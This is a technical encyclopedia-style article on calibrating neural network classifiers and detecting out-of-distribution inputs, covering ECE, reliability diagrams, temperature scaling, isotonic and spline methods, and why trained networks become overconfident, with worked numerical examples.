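# Calibration of neural network confidence and out-of-distribution detection

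## Confidence, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a news story, to one class from a fixed list. It also returns a number between 0 and 1, its confidence, which people read as the chance that the answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between that number and how often the classifier is right. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs unlike the training data, for which the classifier's answer may be worthless however high its confidence. Both subjects arose from the need to know when to rely on a network's output, and researchers often use the same quantities for both. But they are different problems, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

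### From logits to confidence

In the language of probability, a classifier is a model of p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. Consider a network with only two classes, cat and dog. For each photograph it computes one raw score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, so the network passes them through a function called the softmax, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

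p(y = k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a photograph produces a logit of 3 for cat and 1 for dog. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so cat gets 20.1/22.8, or 0.88, and dog gets 0.12. The predicted class is cat, and the confidence is 0.88.

Logits of 12 and 10 would have produced the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards any information in their overall size. It also assigns no probability to "neither of these". With K classes, the confidence can never fall below 1/K, so even a photograph of an airplane is classified as at least 50% cat or at least 50% dog.

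Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so confident mistakes produce large losses. If the photograph above does show a cat, the loss is 0.13. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.13, and it would have been 4.6 if the network had given dog a probability of only 0.01. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss reaches its minimum only where the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. A network that reached this minimum would also be perfectly calibrated, at least on inputs like those in its training data.

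### What calibration promises

The usual definition of perfect calibration, which Guo and colleagues also adopt, is

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it doesn't identify which ones will be wrong. A finite sample is not enough to check it exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Practical measures such as the expected calibration error (ECE) therefore pool predictions with similar confidence.

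The probability in the definition is taken over a distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration is a property of a classifier together with that distribution. The same network may be calibrated on one set of photographs but not on another. Suppose half of the predictions with confidence 0.8 are for photographs taken by day, of which the network classifies 90% correctly, and half are for photographs taken at night, of which it classifies 70% correctly. The network is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level on the mixture, but it is overconfident by ten percentage points on the night photographs alone.

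### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define the detection problem using two distributions over images, P and Q. The network is trained on data from P and tested on images from a mixture of P and Q. The detector must decide whether each test image came from P.

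An input can differ from the training data through covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the input changes but a correct answer still exists, as when the cat-dog classifier is shown a blurred photograph of a cat. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as an airplane, so no answer the classifier can give is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the airplane may still get a confident label if it happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. A blurred airplane combines both shifts, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent axes. In that paper's driving example, one detector would flag a bicycle as an unknown category, and another would flag that night has fallen and that performance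 on familiar categories may suffer.

Semantic shift comes in degrees. Researchers call an input near OOD when its class resembles the training classes and far OOD when it does not. For a classifier of apes and bears, a meerkat is near OOD and a house number is far OOD.

Whether a detector should reject the blurred cat is disputed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most work aims to detect only semantic shift, since people generally want a classifier to cope with blur or a change of style. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse anything that departs from its training distribution. Statistics alone cannot settle the question, because a little blur may count as ordinary variation and a lot as a new distribution, and somebody has to decide where to draw the line for each application.

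### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

Nearly every detector computes a score for each input and accepts the input as familiar if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an out-of-distribution detector. If 99 in 100 inputs are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but never rejects an unfamiliar input. The most common alternative is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing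 gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In an example with 20 photographs of cats and dogs and three of airplanes, confidence is the score. The airplanes score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.55. Twelve of the cats and dogs score above 0.97, seven score between 0.75 and 0.97, and one poor photograph scores 0.52. Twelve animals score higher than the top airplane, and 19 score higher than each of the other two. The animal therefore scores higher in 50 of the 60 possible pairs of one animal and one airplane, and the AUROC is 0.83.

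A second common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the example, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 animals. The threshold then lies above 0.75, and the detector also accepts one of the three airplanes, for an FPR95 of 33%. If the score of one of the seven middling animals drops to 0.53, the AUROC falls only from 0.83 to 0.80. But to keep 19 animals, the threshold has to fall to 0.53, which admits all three airplanes and raises FPR95 to 100%.

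Real results show the same gap between the two measures. Liang and colleagues tested the confidence baseline on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using crops from the Tiny ImageNet collection as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was high, at 95.3%, but the detector accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. Both measures are still used, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Neither depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither gives the fraction of accepted inputs that will be unfamiliar in a given deployment.

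### Three tasks that share a number

Confidence is used in three tasks, and much confusion comes from treating success at one as success at another. The goal of calibration is for confidence values to match the frequency of correct answers. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, uses confidence to rank correct predictions above wrong ones on ID inputs. OOD detection uses a score to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs, regardless of the classifier's answer.

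Calibration and the ability to rank correct predictions above wrong ones are independent. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help in finding the errors, and its AUROC for misclassification detection is 0.5. A classifier that assigns 0.52 whenever it is right and 0.51 whenever it is wrong ranks its predictions perfectly but is badly calibrated. Squaring every confidence would leave any ranking unchanged but turn a well-calibrated 0.8 into 0.64. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) also argue for this independence in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They add that a score perfect at both tasks would have to be 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one, which is impossible for softmax confidence because it cannot drop below 1/K. The NLL depends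 on both qualities, so an improvement in NLL alone does not show which of them improved.

The line between misclassification detection and OOD detection is a matter of what the score should predict. Jaeger and colleagues contrast a "failure label", which records whether the classifier was wrong, with an "outlier label", which records whether the input was foreign to the training data. The two labels often disagree:

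| Input | Predicted class | Is the prediction wrong? | Is the input OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | Cat | No | No |
| Clear photograph of a cat | Dog | Yes | No |
| Heavily blurred cat | Cat | No | Yes, by covariate shift |
| Airplane | Dog | Yes, necessarily | Yes, by semantic shift |

In the second row, the classifier gets the input wrong, but a test of OOD detection still rewards the detector for accepting it. Jaeger and colleagues consider this a serious flaw because researchers in the field usually describe their purpose as preventing classifier errors. The objection is strong when a classifier's errors are the main concern, but weaker when novel inputs are themselves of interest, as in a search for new species.

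A single confidence score can still do tolerably well at several tasks. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. They also fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, which is absurd as a probability of being right, but confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90% because most real digits received even higher scores.

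### Modelling the inputs themselves

All the scores so far come from p(y|x), which detects unfamiliar inputs only indirectly. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that a network that separates cars from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Uncertainty about which label fits also differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits.

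The more direct route is to model p(x), the distribution of the inputs, and reject any input to which the model gives low density. Its best-known early advocate is Bishop, whose *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of error in industrial networks, proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, and tested it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once. Earlier, *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (Smyth and Mellstrom, 1992) used density estimation to build a classifier that could reject classes absent from its training, and reported results on a NASA fault diagnosis task.

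The reason for the proposal is that the classifier had few or no training examples where p(x) is low, so the data did not constrain its answer there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, then report that modern density models can give unfamiliar images higher density than their own training data. They also note that a density becomes a probability only after integration over a region. For instance, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval. A single value of p(x) therefore cannot be read as a statement like "80% likely to be right", and a detector can use it only by comparing it with other values.

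### Why a system that defers needs both

Many proposed uses of classifiers include a fallback. Guo and colleagues describe a car that relies on its other sensors when its vision network is unsure about an obstacle, and a diagnostic network that passes doubtful cases to doctors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of such systems by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons to hand over a case, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous if it lies where classes overlap or where the model fits badly, and more data of the same kind may not help. An input is novel if it is too unlike the training examples. Information about p(y|x) is relevant to ambiguity, and information about p(x) is relevant to novelty.

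Calibration matters when the system has to weigh the risk of an error against the burden of deferring to a doctor. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as having a doctor take a second look, the system should defer whenever the chance of error exceeds one in ten. Deferring when confidence is below 0.9 is then correct only if predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a good ranking is enough, since one can choose the cut-off on held-out data so that, for example, at most 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. They are right for a fixed cut-off, but when the relative harm of errors and deferrals varies from case to case, a calibrated probability avoids the need to fit a new cut-off each time. Both approaches assume that future inputs resemble the held-out data. When Jaeger and colleagues set a cut-off to keep the error rate at 15%,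 it worked on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

Checking both familiarity and confidence seems to work better than checking either alone. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a system that accepts a prediction only if it passes a separate threshold for each. They chose the thresholds on one pair of image sets and tested them on photographs in 100 classes mixed with handwritten digits. They measured performance with the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Confidence alone scored 24.4, familiarity alone 24.9, and the two together 26.0. The gain was modest, and across their wider benchmark the second threshold added very little when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training classes.

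## Measuring calibration and correcting it with temperature scaling

Checking calibration requires labelled examples that the network did not train on. Researchers run the network on them, sort its predictions into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. When the two differ, a small correction applied after training usually removes much of the gap, and the most popular one, temperature scaling, uses a single number.

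### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram is a bar chart with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. For a calibrated network, the bars end on the diagonal. Bars ending below it indicate overconfidence, and bars ending above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from half of the test set or only three images.

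The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. For n predictions in M bins B₁ to B_M, it is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Take a network that makes 100 predictions at three levels of confidence:

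| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07, or 7%.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In the example, the MCE is 0.11. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average. But a nearly empty bin can determine its value. For one small CIFAR-10 network, they measured an ECE of 1.59% and an MCE of 82.35% after the same correction, and they warn that the MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins.

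### What a low ECE can hide

Averaging within a bin can let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.9 to 1. Half of its predictions have a confidence of 0.91 and are all correct, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are correct 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points in each half.

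Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can make calibration error look smaller but not larger. They also measured this effect on a classifier with corrected confidence for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the usual 15 bins, the classifier's error (a version of the ECE that squares the gaps) appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

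Finer bins have their own drawback: each holds fewer predictions, so chance alone can produce gaps. Ten predictions with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.5 will show an average gap of 12 percentage points, because the number of correct answers often differs from five. With 1,000 predictions, the average gap is about one point. The ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so this noise doesn't average out. The placement of the bins also matters. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two usual schemes, bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of predictions. If most confidences are close to 1, equal-width bins put nearly all the predictions into one or two bins.

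The ECE also uses only the highest probability in each prediction. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The ECE checks only the 50%, but the doctor may care most about the 10%. Class-wise calibration, also called marginal calibration, is stricter and requires each class's probabilities to match how often that class occurs. Full calibration requires the entire list of probabilities to match the observed frequencies. This is very hard to measure with many classes because hardly any two predictions share the same list.

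The most serious fault of the ECE is that it gives a perfect score to a classifier that assigns its overall accuracy as the confidence for every input, like the one in the previous section that always assigned 0.8. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrated this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They took a widely used ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 85%, kept its predicted classes, and replaced every confidence with the average accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On the other 40,000 images, the ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling. Accuracy did not change, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have presented this as the best method, even though the new confidence carried no information about which predictions were wrong.

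### Proper scores and newer estimators

The trick shows up in the NLL. In Chidambaram and Ge's test, the trick raised the NLL from 0.65 to 1.45, whereas temperature scaling lowered it to 0.57. The NLL is a proper score, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. So is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened.

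Any proper score splits into a calibration error and a refinement error. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, such as "this prediction is correct", the split is

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[c(1 − c)]

Here p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the fraction of cases with the same p in which the event happens. The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, which is small when the classifier separates cases where the event nearly always happens from cases where it almost never does.

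For the 100 predictions above, the calibration term is 0.0068 and the refinement term is 0.1797, for a Brier score of 0.1865. A model that assigned the overall accuracy of 0.74 to every prediction would have no calibration error, but its refinement term, and so its Brier score, would be 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. This constant model is therefore worse than the miscalibrated network by Brier score but better by ECE.

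*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, ranks methods by the change in Brier score instead of by an estimate of calibration error. The Brier score is a proper score, so it can be split into calibration error and refinement error. A correction that uses only a finished network's output cannot reduce the refinement error, because it has no new information about the input. If the score improves after the correction, calibration must have improved. The benchmark reports the ECE only as a diagnostic, because the ECE favors methods that also use bins.

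This solves the problem of comparing corrections to one network, but not that of stating how miscalibrated a network is. For that purpose several groups have tried to repair the ECE:

- Kumar and colleagues adopt an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the part of the gap due to chance. The number of samples it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the ordinary estimator's grows with the number of bins itself.
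- SmoothECE replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that it needs no setting by hand, because the width of the averaging window equals the resulting error, which a simple search can find.
- *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the logits with random noise before measuring, and proves that the estimate approaches its true value as the sample grows.

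These estimators address binning and noise, but not the problem of the constant predictor, for which SmoothECE was also 0.18% in Chidambaram and Ge's test. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score alongside any calibration error, which seems the minimum a reader should expect.

### From Platt scaling to temperature scaling

John Platt proposed the ancestor of temperature scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. Platt scaling handles two classes. If the classifier gives the positive class a score z, the corrected probability is

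q = σ(az + b), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

The parameter a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them in favor of one class. Minimizing the NLL on held-out examples fits both parameters without changing the classifier.

With K classes, z becomes a list of K logits. The most general extension, matrix scaling, computes softmax(Wz + b), where W is a K × K matrix and b a list of K shifts, so there are K² + K numbers to fit. Vector scaling gives each class one factor and one shift, 2K numbers in all. Temperature scaling drops the shifts and divides all logits by the same positive number T:

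qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top probability at T = 1 is exp(4)/(exp(4) + exp(2) + exp(0)) = 54.6/63.0, or 0.87. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls to 7.4/11.1, or 0.67. At T = 0.5, it is 0.98. As T grows without limit, all three probabilities approach 1/3, and as T approaches zero, the top one approaches 1.

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, and so does the softmax. Accuracy therefore stays the same. With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. An input with logits 2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1, just below the 0.89 of an input with logits 2.8, 0 and 0. At T = 2, the first input has the higher confidence, 0.73 compared with 0.67. Some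 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs use this effect.

Temperature scaling sets T by minimizing the NLL on held-out data, which assumes that future inputs will resemble those data. Guo and colleagues show that at the best T, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the corrected probabilities. In an overconfident network, the true class has a lower average logit than the uncorrected probabilities imply, so the fitted T is above 1.

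Suppose the 100 predictions in the earlier table come from a two-class network and serve as the held-out data. The best T is about 1.7, which changes the confidences 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.85, 0.66 and 0.53 and lowers the ECE from 0.07 to 0.02. The ECE does not reach zero because the top group would need a T of about 1.8, the middle group 1.3 and the bottom group 1. With T at 1.7, the middle group is underconfident by four points.

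Another way to choose T is to make average confidence equal accuracy on the held-out data. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, compared this method with minimizing the NLL on eight image classifiers and got nearly the same results. The largest difference was for a CIFAR-100 network whose ECE was 19.9% before correction. Minimizing the NLL gave T = 2.14 and an ECE of 5.3%, while matching confidence to accuracy gave T = 2.28 and an ECE of 4.8%. For this network, most of the remaining calibration error seems to come from having only one parameter to adjust.

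### The 2017 comparison of correction methods

Guo and colleagues tested the three scaling methods and three binning methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. Before correction, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10% because of how people build and train networks. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on held-out data. Isotonic regression also chooses the bin boundaries, and never gives a higher input a lower output. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages over many possible sets of bins. With more than two classes, they applied the binning methods to one class at a time and rescaled the results to sum to one.

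The pattern is clear in the results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The experiment used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 held-out images for the corrections and 10,000 for testing.

| Correction | ECE | Classification error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
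| BBQ | 5.46% | 28.56% | 1.55 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so with enough data it would have done at least as well. But for 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and there were only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. It overfit those images, and both calibration and accuracy got worse on new ones. On ImageNet, where it would have needed about a million parameters, the fit did not converge.

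Vector scaling had 200 parameters and did not overfit badly, yet it learned nearly the same scaling factor for every class, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Overfitting alone therefore does not explain why one parameter was enough. Guo and colleagues conclude that the miscalibration of these networks is intrinsically low-dimensional, meaning that the logits are too large by roughly the same factor everywhere.

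By their figures, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image tests, so their claim that it outperformed all other methods on images is slightly too strong. It had the lowest ECE in none of the four text tests. But it was never more than one percentage point behind the best method, and no other method was as consistent. It was also the fastest, taking a fraction of a second.

### What later work has established

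In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to two-class forecasts to test their calibration. A value clearly different from 1 meant that the forecasts varied too much or too little.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove several properties that users had mostly taken for granted. The NLL is convex in 1/T, so a simple search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. T has exactly one best value as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets all of them right, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. That would be appropriate if the network never made mistakes, but a perfect score more likely means that the held-out set is too small. Requiring T to be at least 1 is one safeguard.

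They also show that raising T makes the probabilities for any given input more even by practically every measure of spread, including entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the one produced by temperature scaling is closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The overall share of predictions assigned to each class can still shift in unexpected ways.

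Mattei and Loureiro's main new result is that any version of matrix scaling that never changes the predicted class, whatever the logits, must give the same probabilities as temperature scaling for some T. A more flexible correction must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing some predictions. They take this as a reason to prefer temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, although they leave open why it works as well as it does.

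Temperature scaling isn't the ideal correction even in very simple cases. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) considers a plain logistic classifier on two classes of points with bell-shaped distributions of different spread. The ideal correction includes the square of the logit, which no choice of the temperature T can supply. The paper then revives matrix scaling with a penalty on every departure from temperature scaling. The penalty weakens as the held-out set grows, so the method departs from temperature scaling only where the data support it.

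On the ResNet-110 and CIFAR-100 task, temperature scaling lowered the NLL by 0.602, and penalized matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608. Without the penalty, matrix scaling raised it by 35.4. With the penalty, the extra 10,000 parameters did no harm but lowered the NLL by only 0.006 more than temperature scaling, which supports what Guo and colleagues said about this kind of network. On LeNet-5, a much smaller and older design, penalized matrix scaling lowered the NLL by 0.273, about twice the 0.134 from temperature scaling.

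The penalized matrix has a clearer advantage in the wider tests in *CalArena*, which number nearly 2,000. Berta and colleagues found that on image tasks with up to a few hundred classes, it beat about 95% of the competing methods on average. It was too slow to fit for ImageNet, where ensemble temperature scaling did best and ordinary temperature scaling came third. Ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted average of the rescaled probabilities, the original probabilities and an even split over all classes, with the weights fitted on held-out data.

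### Where isotonic and spline methods do better

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the miscalibration. It finds the non-decreasing step function from old to new probabilities that has the smallest squared error on the held-out data. In the 100-prediction example, it would return exactly 0.84, 0.70 and 0.55, which temperature scaling could only approximate. But the value 0.55 would be based on 11 correct predictions out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.75. Isotonic regression is useful when the miscalibration has an irregular shape and there are enough examples to estimate it.

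The class-by-class approach has few positive examples for each class, only about 25 when 25,000 ImageNet images are held out. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) proposes keeping the predicted class and correcting only its confidence, using a single function fitted to whether the prediction is correct. All 25,000 images are used to fit that function, and accuracy cannot change because the predicted classes stay the same. The ECE on ImageNet, averaged over networks of the same family, was as follows.

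| Network family | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic, class by class | Isotonic, confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 15.26% | 2.65% | 3.05% | 0.79% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 4.40% | 4.09% | 3.60% | 0.77% |
| CLIP | 1.96% | 1.89% | 2.35% | 0.92% |

These are large gains over temperature scaling for someone who needs only the confidence, but the method discards the probabilities of the other classes. Histogram binning on confidence alone reached an even lower ECE, about 0.5% for the ResNets and transformers, but it gives all predictions in a bin the same value and so cannot rank them. For applications that need a ranking, the paper recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) uses another variant, which pools the probabilities of all classes to fit one strictly increasing function and so also preserves accuracy.

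Step functions map different inputs to the same output, which raises the refinement error. They can also assign a probability of zero to a class that turns out to be correct, which makes the NLL infinite. In Chidambaram and Ge's ImageNet test, class-by-class isotonic regression produced an infinite NLL and lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 83.8%.

Spline calibration avoids the steps by fitting a smooth curve with a penalty on sharp bends. In *CalArena*, it placed fourth on average among both two-class and multi-class methods, ahead of temperature scaling and well ahead of isotonic regression. It did best on tabular data with few classes. It fell behind on image sets with many classes because it too works class by class.

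Kumar and colleagues wanted stepped outputs because no finite number of bins can establish the true calibration error of a network that can output any value between 0 and 1. Their scaling-binning method first fits a smooth function, then replaces its outputs with the average in each bin, so only a limited set of values needs checking. With 100 bins, its calibration error on ImageNet was one-fifth that of histogram binning.

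With two classes, temperature scaling also cannot correct a general bias toward one class, because a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for every T. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling did not correct the probabilities of classifiers that predicted which customers would leave a telephone company. The classifiers were groups of decision trees, and giving extra weight to the rarer class had pushed their probabilities into two clusters. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five classifiers, and Platt scaling, which includes the shift b that temperature scaling drops, halved the ECE of the two worst.

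## Why trained networks are overconfident or underconfident

Networks become overconfident mainly because training can keep lowering the loss after a network classifies all its training examples correctly. It does so by raising confidence, which then also rises on new inputs, including those the network gets wrong. Several common training methods lower confidence, and some recent image classifiers are underconfident. Language models are usually well calibrated after pretraining, but later stages of training can make their calibration worse.

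### Depth, width, normalization and weight decay

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

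To find out what had changed, they varied four features of the networks and their training:

- Depth: in ResNets with 64 filters per layer, ECE grew substantially as they added layers.
- Width: in ResNets with 14 layers, ECE also grew as they added filters to each layer.
- Batch normalization, which keeps the distribution of values inside a network steady during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. This happened at both low and high learning rates.
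- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved the calibration of the 110-layer ResNet. ECE kept falling as they strengthened the penalty well beyond the point where accuracy was best.

Guo and colleagues wrote that high capacity and weak regularization go together with miscalibration, but that they could not claim causality. This caution is reasonable because adding layers changes both a network's accuracy and how closely it fits its training data, so the experiment doesn't show which of these affects calibration. They also found it difficult to say how batch normalization affects the final predictions.

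Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate tenfold after 250 passes through the training data. Test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both dropped at once. Over the rest of training, test error fell from 29% to 27%, but test NLL rose again. The network was overfitting, which harmed its probabilities but not its predicted classes, so selecting a network by accuracy alone would have favored a later version with worse probabilities.

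### How larger logits lower the training loss

Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly. For an example with true class y, the loss is

loss = log(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵧ exp(−(zᵧ − zⱼ)))

The true class has the highest logit, so every difference zᵧ − zⱼ is positive. Doubling all the logits doubles these differences, which shrinks every exponential and lowers the loss without changing the predicted classes. Multiplying by any other factor above 1 also lowers the loss, so no finite set of logits minimizes it, and training can always reduce it a little further by enlarging the weights.

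On test data, the network makes mistakes, and for each mistake at least one of the differences is negative. Enlarging the logits then eventually raises the loss. The simplest case is a two-class test set on which the winning logit always exceeds the other by the same margin s. The confidence is then σ(s) for every input, where σ is the function from Platt scaling. If the accuracy is a, the average loss and its slope are

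L(s) = a · log(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − a) · log(1 + exp(s))

dL/ds = σ(s) − a

The loss is lowest when the confidence σ(s) equals the accuracy a. On training data with an accuracy of 1, the slope is σ(s) − 1, which is negative for every s, so the loss keeps falling as s increases. The table compares the two cases for a network that is right on 90% of test examples and all training examples.

| Margin s | Confidence | Test loss | Training loss |
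|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.413 | 0.313 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.507 | 0.007 |

Increasing the margin from 2.2 to 5 cuts the training loss by more than 90% but raises the test loss by more than half. Confidence rises to 0.993, but the error rate stays at 10%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 2.3 would bring the margin back to 2.2.

The same process is visible in real networks, although their margins vary from input to input. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked its correct and wrong test predictions separately. After the first cut in the learning rate, average test NLL and ECE both rose markedly. The wrong predictions accounted for the whole increase in NLL, which continued to fall on the correct ones. The network became more confident in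 both groups, which Mukhoti and colleagues attribute to growing weights. Weight growth would also explain why weight decay helps.

Stopping training earlier is not a satisfactory remedy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the stopping point with the lowest ECE on held-out data, test ECE improved, but test error was significantly higher. The network was still learning to classify while its probabilities were getting worse, as in Guo and colleagues' training curve.

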